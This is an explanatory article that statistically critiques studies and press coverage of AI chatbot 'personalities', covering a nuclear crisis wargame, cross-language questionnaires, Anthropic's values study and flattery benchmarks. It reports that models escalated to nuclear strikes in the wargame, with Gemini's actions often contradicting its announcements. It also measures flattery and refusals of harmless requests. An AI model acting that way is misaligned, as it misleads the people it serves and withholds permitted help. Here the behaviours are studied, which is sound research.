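The record is compatible with a Claude that wins less than half its games and a Gemini that wins more than half. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two rates are the same, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test asks how often a split at least as uneven as 8–4 against 4–8 would come up if both models had the same chance of winning. There are 12 wins to distribute over 24 results, and the probability that exactly $k$ of them go to Claude is

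$$\frac{\binom{12}{k}\binom{12}{12-k}}{\binom{24}{12}}$$

Adding this up for $k \geq 8$ gives 0.11, and including equally uneven splits in Gemini's favour doubles it to $p \approx 0.22$. A difference at least this large would therefore occur by chance in more than one comparison in five. Even if the true win rates were 67 and 33%, detecting the gap reliably would take over 30 independent games per model.

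Fisher's test also assumes that the results are independent, but they are not, because every game that Claude won against Gemini is also a game that Gemini lost. Claude and GPT-5.2 drew their series 3–3, as did Gemini and GPT-5.2, so the whole ranking comes from the six games between Claude and Gemini, of which Claude won five. Two equal players would produce a result of 5–1 or more extreme, in either direction, with a probability of $14/64$, again about 0.22. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in all the findings.

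### A hawk, a madman, and Jekyll and Hyde

Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini "the madman". He bases these labels mainly on how the models escalated and how far their actions matched their announcements, not just on wins and losses. Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won.

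| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won–lost, no deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Won–lost, deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Average action, no deadline | 187 | 78 | 183 |
| Average action, deadline | 198 | 200 | 180 |
| Action matched announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Fisher's test on its wins gives $p \approx 0.06$, which is suggestive at best. Its behaviour is much stronger evidence of a deadline effect, because it crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. The same test gives $p \approx 0.003$ for that difference, or about 0.007 if the game GPT-5.2 played against itself counts only once.

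GPT-5.2's label therefore reflects its situation as much as its character. On the final turn of a contest for mineral rights, the model wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a nuclear weapon and won. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training discourages aggression until the pressure becomes great enough, but admits that nobody outside the company can prove it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the change is that a player who is behind on the last turn can win by escalating and has no later turns in which to face the consequences. Affonso found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 also abandon cooperation in the last round, which can be explained without assuming that either model has two personalities.

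The scenarios also differed in more than their deadlines. Those with a deadline included the imminent nuclear attack and the threatened overthrow, while those without one concerned alliances and rising powers. Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario. The contest for minerals helps his case, since defeat there meant economic loss rather than destruction.

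Claude's results also reversed, although its average action was almost the same with and without a deadline. It started losing because GPT-5.2 became more aggressive. With deadlines, the average actions of all three models were between 180 and 200, so those averages alone would not distinguish the "hawk" from the "madman".

"Calculating hawk" is still a reasonable summary of Claude's moves in this game. Claude threatened strategic strikes in 64% of its games, compared with 36% for GPT-5.2 and 29% for Gemini. At low levels of conflict it usually did what it had announced, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60 to 70% of its moves. It never started an all-out war. Affonso might have called a later Claude Sonnet a fair-minded partner, based on its cooperation games.

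Gemini's label has a more specific problem, because some of its remarks repeat the game's briefing almost word for word. The briefing described Premier Beta, the leader of one side, as "unpredictable", "cunning" and "dramatic", with a style that was "intuitive with bravado". Gemini then wrote of projecting "an image of unpredictable bravado" for the sake of State Beta. Payne reads such remarks as a deliberate strategy, but Claude also echoed the briefing when it played Beta, writing of "my unpredictable reputation".

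Payne answers that every model played both roles and that their distinctive behaviour persisted in either one. The models also used the same briefing differently. Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, a measure that doesn't depend on its choice of words. So the briefing cannot explain everything. Separate counts for Alpha and Beta would show how much of Gemini's "madman" behaviour comes from the role it was given.

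### Whether the characters appeared twice

Payne also sees "striking parallels" between the characters in the nuclear game and those in the prisoner's dilemma, although the two games used different generations of models. His article for the university again describes GPT as the optimist, Claude as "savvy and flexible" and Gemini as ruthless. If each company's models really did behave alike across versions and games, that would be good evidence that they have some lasting traits.

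The adjectives used for each company's models are more consistent than the measurements. In the clearest result of 2025, Gemini adapted to the time horizon and OpenAI's model did not. The reverse happened in the nuclear game, where GPT-5.2's average action more than doubled under a deadline and Gemini's did not change. Live Science even uses "ruthless", the word earlier applied to Gemini, for GPT-5.2 facing a deadline.

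Claude's two characters are also hard to reconcile. The abstract of Payne and Alloui-Cros describes it as "the most forgiving reciprocator", which does not fit the label "hawkish". The later paper calls the same model "a flexible and sophisticated strategist". But Claude 3 Haiku played in only one tournament, with a single probability of the game ending, so nobody had tested whether it could adapt to different conditions.

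The same researcher also interpreted both experiments, and he knew the earlier characters when he named the later ones. With three companies and three loose descriptions, a random pairing would match all three one time in six. A more convincing test would have someone else predict each model's moves from the 2025 results, or assign the characters without knowing which model was which.

The companies' models were also unevenly matched. GPT-5.2 was what Payne calls OpenAI's "latest frontier model", Gemini 3 Flash was a preview from Google's lighter range, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4 was from May 2025, nine months before the paper. Differences between the three could reflect size or age as easily as how each company trains its models.

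Gemini 3 Flash is the only model in both the nuclear game and the study of 25 models. Its play in the study would not have given an opponent reason to call it a madman. Affonso found it more cooperative than any other model not made by Anthropic, and quite easy to predict. It cooperated 84% of the time after an opponent cooperated and almost never after an opponent defected.

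## Personality scores that change with the language of the test

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved differently in the two studies of cooperation, but the games differed in too many ways to show why. Questionnaires allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can keep the items and change only the language. Researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China did this with five chatbots and published the results in *Royal Society Open Science*. ChatGPT scored as more open than DeepSeek in English but less open in Chinese.

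### One questionnaire, two rankings

The team tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 from the Chinese company Baidu, and Le Chat from the French company Mistral between January and March 2025. Each chatbot filled in the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese. Le Chat also answered it in French. The openness scores below, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian report on the study.

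| | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 4.74 | 4.03 | −0.71 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.38 | 4.81 | +0.43 |
| Higher score | ChatGPT-4o, by 0.36 | DeepSeek-V3, by 0.78 | |

The openness scale has 12 items on curiosity, imagination and interest in art. ChatGPT's drop of 0.71 is equivalent to scoring one point lower on eight or nine of them. Half the items are reverse-keyed, so a response bias should largely cancel out and is unlikely to explain a change of this size.

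ChatGPT scored as more open-minded than DeepSeek in English but less so in Chinese, so which model a newspaper called more open-minded could depend on which results it saw. The summary of Gouin-Peyrot's (2026) French article, *Selon cette nouvelle étude, les chatbots IA changent de "personnalité"*, states that Mandarin makes language models more open-minded, which is true of DeepSeek but false of ChatGPT. In Brazil, França (2026), in *Estudo revela que ChatGPT e Gemini podem ter "dupla personalidade"*, wrote that the two chatbots "may have" a dual personality. The "may" and the inverted commas make the claim more cautious, but the phrase still suggests that a chatbot contains two characters, when the study found two sets of questionnaire scores. PCWPlus has a similar headline, but its text includes the researchers' warning that the scores do not show that the models have real personalities.

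### Why 30 runs do not settle the ranking

Thirty repetitions reduce the effect of chance, but they don't necessarily prevent this kind of contradiction. How much they help depends on how much a model's score varies from run to run. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues gave GPT-4o a Big Five inventory 20 times. Its openness score averaged 4.68, close to the 4.74 that the Chinese team found in English, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

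If every model in the Chinese study had the same spread, $\sigma = 0.25$, the standard error of the difference between two averages of $n = 30$ runs would be

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.25\sqrt{\frac{2}{30}} \approx 0.065$$

ChatGPT's lead in English is then more than five standard errors, and DeepSeek's lead in Chinese is twelve. Chance can't plausibly explain either lead. More runs would make both rankings more certain but wouldn't resolve the contradiction between them.

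To see why, it helps to split a model's average score into parts. For model $m$ in language $\ell$,

$$\bar y_{m\ell} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_\ell + \gamma_{m\ell} + \bar\varepsilon_{m\ell}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is what the model adds in every language, and $\beta_\ell$ is what the language adds for every model. The term $\gamma_{m\ell}$ belongs to the particular combination of model and language, and $\bar\varepsilon_{m\ell}$ is the leftover noise. Repetition shrinks only the noise. A headline about which model is more open is a claim about $\alpha_m$, but a test in one language measures $\alpha_m + \gamma_{m\ell}$ and cannot separate the two.

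In the four scores above, $\alpha$ is 0.105 in DeepSeek's favour, $\beta$ is 0.07 in favour of English, and $\gamma$ is 0.285. In squared terms, the combination of model and language accounts for 84% of the variation between the four scores, and the model alone accounts for 11%. Averaged over both languages, DeepSeek scores 0.21 points higher than ChatGPT. But weighting English and Chinese equally is arbitrary, and ChatGPT would lead if English counted for more than about 68% of the average.

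Repeating a personality test keeps the order and wording of the questions fixed, as well as the language. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) varied both order and wording in tests of 25 open models, with more than two million responses, and found that the scores were unstable. A researcher who asks the same questions in the same order 30 times will not see any of that instability.

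### A translated item may not be the same item

One openness item in the BFI-2 describes a person as "complex, a deep thinker". The everyday Chinese word for "complex", *fuza*, can suggest that a person is hard to read or not quite straightforward. Someone equally curious in both languages might agree with the English item but hesitate over a literal Chinese translation. Good translators look for such problems, but they cannot remove every difference in tone across sixty items.

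Measurement invariance would require a given level of openness to produce the same answers whichever language the test is in. Suppose a model's average score is

$$y_{m\ell} = \nu_\ell + \lambda_\ell\,\theta_{m\ell}$$

where $\theta_{m\ell}$ is the model's openness in that language, $\nu_\ell$ reflects how easy the items are to agree with, and $\lambda_\ell$ reflects how strongly the answers depend on the trait. To compare scores across languages, a researcher needs both $\nu$ and $\lambda$ to be equal in English and Chinese. If $\nu$ is lower in Chinese, every respondent will look less open there without being so.

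A harsher translation could therefore explain ChatGPT's lower score in Chinese, but not DeepSeek's higher one. If both models interpret the items in the same way, a change in $\nu$ moves both scores by the same amount, so it cannot explain the 1.14-point gap between their two changes. Either the models' self-descriptions shift in different directions between the two languages, or the models interpret some of the translated items differently from each other, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

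Psychologists usually check whether a translated test measures the same thing as the original by giving both versions to bilingual people, or by collecting large samples in each language and checking whether people with the same overall level answer each item alike. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?* notes that tests need careful adjustment even between groups of people, and finds that models' answers deviate systematically from typical human ones. The check is harder for models, because 30 runs of ChatGPT are close to 30 copies of one respondent. Giving the questionnaire in both languages to the simulated respondents of the Cambridge study would at least provide some variety. An easier control is to paraphrase the items in English. If a paraphrase moves ChatGPT's score as much as the Chinese version does, the change of language is probably not the cause.

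The effect also depends on what the test measures. *Beyond BFI* (2025) scored models for optimism and pessimism by having them associate everyday words with comedy or tragedy. Llama-3.1-70B's pessimism score rose from 0.30 in English to 0.47 in Chinese, but GPT-4o's results hardly differed between the two languages. The GPT-4o result does not contradict the Chinese study, because optimism and openness are different traits, but it is evidence against any general claim that ChatGPT has a different personality in Chinese.

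The Open University of Catalonia (UOC) ran the headline *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*. UOC compares the effect to cultural frame switching, the tendency of bilingual people to present themselves somewhat differently in each of their languages. The researchers called the variation "weak yet significant". They also found that when ChatGPT conversed in English with speakers from different countries, its answers changed and it adopted stereotypes of each country.

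### Does the developer's country explain the difference?

ChatGPT, which is American, scored higher on openness in English, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese, scored higher in Chinese. Two models are very little evidence that chatbots are most open in the language of the country where they were made. If the direction of each model's change were a coin toss, this pattern would appear one time in four.

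The Chinese team compared its results with human data and found no close match between a model's answers and those of people in its developer's country. *Los idiomas cambian la personalidad de los chatbots* (2026), from the Spanish-language technology site RedUSERS, includes this finding in its summary, which makes it one of the better short accounts of the study.

Gemini allows a more direct test of the home-language idea because Google is as American as OpenAI, so Gemini should react to a change of language roughly as ChatGPT does. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared 840 responses from Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.4 to ten personal dilemmas in seven languages, measuring individualism rather than openness. When the researchers switched from English to a country's own language, Gemini's advice became more individualist, Claude's became more collectivist and GPT-5.4's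 hardly changed, even though all three models are American. The researchers used Google Translate for the prompts, so some of the difference may come from how the models handle machine-translated text, but a shared home country should have made them handle that text alike too.

Models from different countries can also shift in the same direction when the language changes. Çelebi (2025), in *LLMs show distinct cultural biases in English vs Chinese prompts*, reports on a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Jackson Lu and Lu Doris Zhang that compared GPT with Baidu's Ernie. Both models valued autonomy and formal logic more in English and social harmony more in Chinese. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whose openness scores had moved in opposite directions, both gave the same description of a troubled friend a higher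 depression rating when the key message was in English. ChatGPT's average rating was 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese.

That study also tested language and culture separately. ChatGPT gave higher depression ratings when the people described lived in China (68.6) than when they lived in the United States (66.3). Writing the prompt in Chinese had lowered the ratings, so the language of a prompt cannot simply be treated as a proxy for culture. Naming a country also doesn't make a model answer like the people who live there. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that models gave more individualist advice than survey data would suggest for nearly every country. The exception was Japan, where the models' answers fitted traditional stereotypes better than Japanese people's current survey responses.

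The developer's country therefore explains little of this. A better explanation would probably involve the text each model learned from in each language and the later training that shaped its conversational style, but developers publish few details of either.

### What Claude writes in 20 languages

A developer can study its own model in ways that outsiders cannot. On 13 July 2026, Anthropic published *Claude’s values across models and languages*, based on 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task, such as giving feedback or advice. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to Tran (2026) in *Why AI behaves differently in different languages*. Anthropic studied what Claude had already written in these conversations rather than giving it a questionnaire.

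The sample drew equally on three models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and on the 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language. Anthropic's software used Claude to mark each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in each conversation. The team then controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and condensed values that tend to appear together into four axes. These run from warmth to rigour, from deference to caution, from depth to brevity, and from candour to execution, meaning a polished and confident answer.

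Warmth and rigour varied the most between languages. Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas. It leaned furthest towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

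The models differed too. Sonnet 4.6 sat 0.14 standard deviations from the average towards deference and Opus 4.7 sat 0.24 towards caution, a gap of $d = 0.38$. If positions on the axis roughly follow a bell curve, the probability that a random Sonnet conversation is more deferential than a random Opus 4.7 conversation is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right) = \Phi(0.27) \approx 0.61$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A coin toss would give 0.50. With about 100,000 conversations per model, Anthropic can measure such a gap very precisely, but a user who compared one chat with each model would often get the opposite impression. Anthropic itself calls the differences between models small relative to the variation across conversations.

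The Decoder describes other limits of the method. The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the statistical controls. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the comparison. Anthropic checked for language bias in the labelling but could not fully rule it out. This is the measurement invariance problem again, with an LLM judge in place of a questionnaire. If a polite formula is routine in Arabic and the judge labels it as warmth, Claude will look warmer in Arabic than an Arabic speaker would find it.

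Anthropic's comparison of models also averages over languages. Such an average can hide a reversal between languages, as the openness scores of ChatGPT and DeepSeek show. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.6 is the warmest of the three in Hindi as well as in English.

Some press accounts misreported these modest results. The summary of Tran's article in The Week described Claude in Arabic as showing greater warmth "than other language models", but Anthropic compared Claude only with itself, in other languages and other versions. The mistake is easy to make because "other languages" and "other language models" look so similar, but it changes a finding about Arabic into a claim that Claude is warmer than competitors such as ChatGPT.

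In Taiwan, *Claude的雙重人格30萬則對話揭露英文AI為何比中文更刻薄？* (張, 2026) gave Claude a "dual personality" and asked why AI is meaner in English than in Chinese. 張 writes that Anthropic confirmed that Claude switches personality with language, but Anthropic wrote about values and gave no personality test that could confirm this. Challenging an assumption is also not the same as being mean. 張 attributes the difference to blunt English-language forums and code reviews and to Chinese habits of saving face. This may be right, but Anthropic states that it does not yet know which properties of the training data are responsible. 張 also recommends English for debugging code, although the study covered only subjective tasks.

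### Results about models that people no longer use

The news about openness reached readers in October 2026, at least 18 months after the last test. That delay is normal for a journal article, but a chatbot can change considerably in that time. Readers can't see the delay from a brand name in a headline, because the product was called "ChatGPT" both when it was tested and when the news appeared. "Le Chat" is even less specific, because it refers to a service rather than the model Mistral was running behind it.

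The Mainz study also tested older models. *Scientific Reports* published it on 3 November 2026, and Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz issued its press release a day later. The study covered seven models: Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 2 from Google, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4o from OpenAI, Orca 2 and Phi-3 from Microsoft, and Llama-3 from Meta. The newest, Gemini 2.5, dates from 2025, and by November 2026 none of the seven was its developer's leading model. Somebody who read the press release and then opened ChatGPT or Gemini would have been talking to a later model. The results still describe Llama-3, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and Orca 2 wherever they are in use, because anyone can download these models and a downloaded copy does not change.

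The psychologists Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff asked all their questions in German. They covered the Big Five and self-esteem, and their open questions were about interests, hopes for the future and behaviour under stress. They collected 140 texts, ten from each model and one from each of the 70 people. The models described themselves favourably, and human raters scored them higher than the people on every trait, above all on emotional stability. The raters had only the self-descriptions to go on, so their scores offer limited independent support for what the models said about themselves.

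Such results carry over to newer models for some traits but not others. Sakai and colleagues gave the same inventory to three generations of OpenAI models, 20 times each, and compared the averages with those of an earlier human sample.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
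| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

All three generations presented themselves as more conscientious, more agreeable and less neurotic than people. This matches the Mainz result, which came from different models and a different human sample. The finding looks durable, at least for self-reports from OpenAI's models. A headline calling ChatGPT an extravert would have gone out of date, because GPT-3.5 Turbo scored well above the human average on extraversion but both of its successors scored slightly below it. Rankings of rival models are likely to go out of date even faster, because they can change whenever either company releases a new version, as happened with cooperation in games.

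Reporters can address this in one sentence. PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, an article on the study by Sakai and colleagues, warns that the findings may not apply to other versions of the same models. Naming the version may not be enough, though. An earlier study in *Royal Society Open Science*, from the University of Novi Sad in Serbia, tested seven models at two points in time. According to Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, Llama 3 and GPT-4o answered fairly consistently, but GPT-4 and Gemini were less reliable. The test date would therefore be as useful to readers as the model's name.

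The Mainz team also found that human raters correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a text 83% of the time, compared with 67% for the chatbots that did the same task. Guessing would have been right half the time. Gemma and Gemini, the best of the chatbots, did about as well as the average person. This second main result may become outdated sooner than the personality profiles, because the people relied mainly on the length of the AI texts and their stilted, technical language, and a developer can change both with the next release.

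## Rankings of warmth and flattery, and whether models describe themselves correctly

The raters in the Mainz study read what the models had written about themselves. A benchmark can also score their other writing, such as a reply to a user who wants praise for a business plan. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, published AA-PersonalityBench, which takes this approach. A headline about it called Google's Gemini 4 Argon prone to flattery and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 persuasive.

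Writing samples are better evidence for this kind of headline than questionnaires, because flattery is a behavior that raters can look for in a chatbot's replies. But "prone to flattery" suggests that Gemini flatters people often, and a model can rank first for flattery even if it seldom flatters anyone. The word "persuasive" is also a problem, because raters can judge whether a text sounds persuasive, but finding out whether it persuades readers requires measuring their opinions before and after they read it.

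### What a score of 100 means

Many rankings convert raw results to a scale from 0 to 100. A common method gives 0 to the lowest model tested and 100 to the highest. If $x_i$ is the share of model $i$'s replies that flatter the user, its score is

$$S_i = 100\,\frac{x_i - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

The table applies this to the invented models Alder, Birch and Cedar, and then adds a fourth, Dogwood.

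| Model | Replies that flatter | Score among three models | Score among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 5% | 50 | 5 |
| Cedar | 6% | 100 | 9 |
| Dogwood | 26% | – | 100 |

Cedar scores 100 for flattery although only 6% of its replies contain any. When Dogwood is added to the comparison, Cedar's score falls to 9, even though its replies are the same. On a fixed scale, where the score is the percentage of flattering replies, 100 would mean that a model flattered the user every time. Readers of a headline about Gemini's flattery would need to know which kind of scale it was based on, and they would learn more from the raw percentage than from either the score or the rank.

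Some rankings are open about this. EQ-Bench, in a version from May 2025, scored models from 0 to 10 on features such as warmth and assertiveness, and coloured each score by how it compared with other models' scores. Its overall ranking used Elo scores, which come from comparing two models' answers to the same prompt many times over. On the usual Elo scale, a model with rating $R_i$ beats one with rating $R_j$ with probability

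$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of the comparisons. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would change nothing. If a judge compared answers for warmth this way, the least rude of several rude models would rank first. EQ-Bench described its Elo score as "a relative ranking score" and showed a 95% confidence interval for each model.

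An Elo score can also be tied to fixed points. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company sets one version of GPT-5.5 at 1,000 points for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. It freezes each model's rating when it adds the model, and converts a rating $R$ into $(R - 500)/2000$, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A full score therefore requires 2,500 points regardless of which other models are in the table, and adding a new model cannot lower an older model's score the way adding Dogwood lowered Cedar's.

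### Which product, and which prompts

A ranking depends on how the tester reaches the model, as well as on the scale. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring differences in style, includes an example in which several models explain what HTTP stands for. All of them get it right, but the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT uses more bold type and emojis than the version OpenAI sells to programmers. Emojis may well make a reply seem warmer, so a ranking based on the programmers' versions could be wrong about the chatbots that most readers use.

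The prompts matter at least as much. The Würzburg study used only messages in which a user wanted approval for something questionable. This tests well whether a model gives in, but the resulting percentage would overstate how often flattery occurs in ordinary conversations, many of which are about things like spreadsheets or train times. A test with neutral prompts might give every model a low score and miss a large difference that appears only when users ask for praise.

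Randomness settings may also differ between models. Artificial Analysis generally uses a temperature of 0.6 for models that reason before replying and 0 for other models. This may make little difference to a maths score, but a style ranking with these settings would compare one model's most probable reply with a randomly sampled reply from another. Repeated samples would therefore be especially important for the reasoning models.

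### How the weights decide the winner

Anyone who combines several traits into one ranking has to decide how much each should count. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, a team led from the MIT Media Lab, ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models. They took 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks and used an LLM judge to look for them in the conversations. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model had six conversations per measure.

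Some of the measures describe desirable behaviour, such as supporting a user's own learning, and others describe harmful behaviour. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.9 percentage points for showing desirable behaviours and 38.6 points for avoiding harmful ones.

Those two gaps show how much power the weights have. Let $D$ be a model's score for desirable behaviour, $A$ its score for avoiding harm, and $w$ the weight on the first. The combined score is

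$$C = wD + (1-w)A$$

Suppose that one model led by the full 15.9 points on $D$ and another by the full 38.6 points on $A$. The first would come out ahead only if

$$15.9\,w > 38.6\,(1-w) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w > 0.71$$

With equal weights, the model that is better at avoiding harm would easily rank first. Equal weights give more influence to whichever score varies more, so they aren't neutral. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might be happy with that ranking, while someone who wants a writing coach might prefer one that gives more weight to $D$.

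Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that rankings shifted with the weighting, the benchmark and the age of the simulated user. Their website lets visitors filter the ranking by age and trace a total back to the measures and transcripts behind it. This is better than publishing only a total, because a reader who disagrees with the weights can look at the separate results. A single score for "good for people" would average together, for instance, the models' common strength in emotional support and their weaker results on learning and skill development, where they showed the desirable behaviours in only 45.9% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable ones in 16.3%.

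The benchmark's name could also mislead a headline writer. The researchers scored what models did in simulated conversations, so the results show which models behaved in ways experts consider good for people, not whether real users ended up happier or better educated.

The researchers also checked the judge. In the cases that experts reviewed, the majority of experts agreed with it 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.667. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

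$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

These figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.50, as expected when both sides answer yes about half the time. So the judge did much better than guessing, but disagreed with the experts in one case out of six.

What this does to a ranking depends on where the disagreements fall. Treat the experts as correct, and let $p$ be the true share of conversations in which a model misbehaves and $e$ the judge's error rate. The judge then reports a share of

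$$p' = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p$$

If $e$ is one in six for every model, a true gap of 12 points shrinks to 8, but the order stays the same. If instead Alder and Birch both misbehave in 30% of conversations, and the judge errs in 10% of Alder's cases and 23% of Birch's, the measured rates will be 34% for Alder and 39% for Birch. The average error rate is still about one in six, but the five-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. A ranking therefore needs a separate agreement figure for each model, because an overall figure could hide this kind of difference.

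### A questionnaire written for chatbots

Asking a model to describe itself takes far less work than scoring thousands of its replies, so accurate self-descriptions would be useful. Earlier tests of their accuracy mostly used questionnaires written for people. When the answers failed to predict behaviour, the reason could be either that models lack or don't report accurate information about how they behave, or that questions about parties and small talk don't correspond to anything a chatbot does.

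Contreras, an independent researcher, removed the second reason by writing 300 items about things chatbots actually do, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding unwanted disclaimers. Of these, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half reverse-keyed. The other 60 described a scenario and offered four options. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each in a new conversation at a temperature of 1. Including a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the models gave about 258,000 answers.

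Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. This produced five groups, containing 100 of the 240 statements, that describe a model's self-reported responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Flattery was not one of the five, although the questionnaire included items on sycophantic agreement.

The questionnaire is excellent by the usual standards of reliability. Cronbach's α was at least 0.93 for each of the five scales, and scores hardly changed between runs. Contreras found the same five groups when analysing the first 15 runs and the last 15 separately. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so their agreement is better evidence that the results are repeatable than that they would hold for other models. In a harder test, which left out one developer at a time, the groups mostly stayed the same, but the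 verbosity scale looked quite different without OpenAI's four models.

Self-report may be a poor way to rank models. The statements and the scenarios covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour but put the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. A model could rank first for caution when it rated statements about itself and last when it chose between courses of action.

Some newer tests replace statements with situations. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026), in *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, describe how Google Research turned established questionnaires into situational judgment tests and compared models' responses with what most people would do. Scenarios are closer to the way people use chatbots, which is a good reason to prefer them. But Contreras's result means that a scenario test may rank models differently from the questionnaire it came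 from.

### What people saw in the replies

To observe behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 prompts, each inviting one of the five behaviours without requiring it. Each model answered every prompt five times, producing 2,500 replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the replies as LLM judges, each skipping those from its own developer's models. In addition, 151 people gave 906 ratings to a sample of 300 replies, about 12 per model. The table shows how well the three sources agreed on the differences between models.

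| Trait | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive: adapts, structures, engages | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deferential: stays in scope, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guarded: cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Bold: original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbose: disclaimers, preambles, offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
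| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

A correlation between models translates into something a headline writer can use. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the probability that two measures put a random pair of models in the same order is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.09$, this is 53%. Averaged over the five traits, comparing two models by asking them about themselves would agree with human raters only slightly more often than tossing a coin. For guardedness, where the correlation is −0.14, it would agree less often than tossing a coin. For $r = 0.51$, the figure is 67%, so LLM judges would agree with human raters considerably more often, but would still disagree with them about one pair in three.

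Noise in the human ratings could explain a low correlation, since two people often see the same reply differently. If $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

The reliability of the human averages ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, so even a perfect self-report would have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78. Correcting for this raised the correlation for verbosity to 0.71 but left the other four between −0.18 and 0.26.

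Guardedness is the most informative case because it had the most reliable human ratings and the closest agreement between people and LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average.

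With only 25 models, the intervals for single traits are wide. The 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.46 for responsiveness and from −0.18 to 0.70 for verbosity, so self-reports on one of these traits may be moderately accurate. The average over all five traits is more certain, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. This is enough to reject the general idea that a chatbot's self-description is a usable guide to how it compares with others.

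Counting things in the replies gave a similar result. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably more words ($r = 0.12$), though they made somewhat more unprompted offers of help (0.35). Counts can also mislead. Contreras used software to search the replies for typical refusal phrases, and people rated models with more of these phrases as *less* guarded (−0.42). Contreras therefore did not interpret that count, but an analyst without human ratings could have unknowingly published a reversed ranking.

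### Why an LLM judge is a poor witness for a self-report

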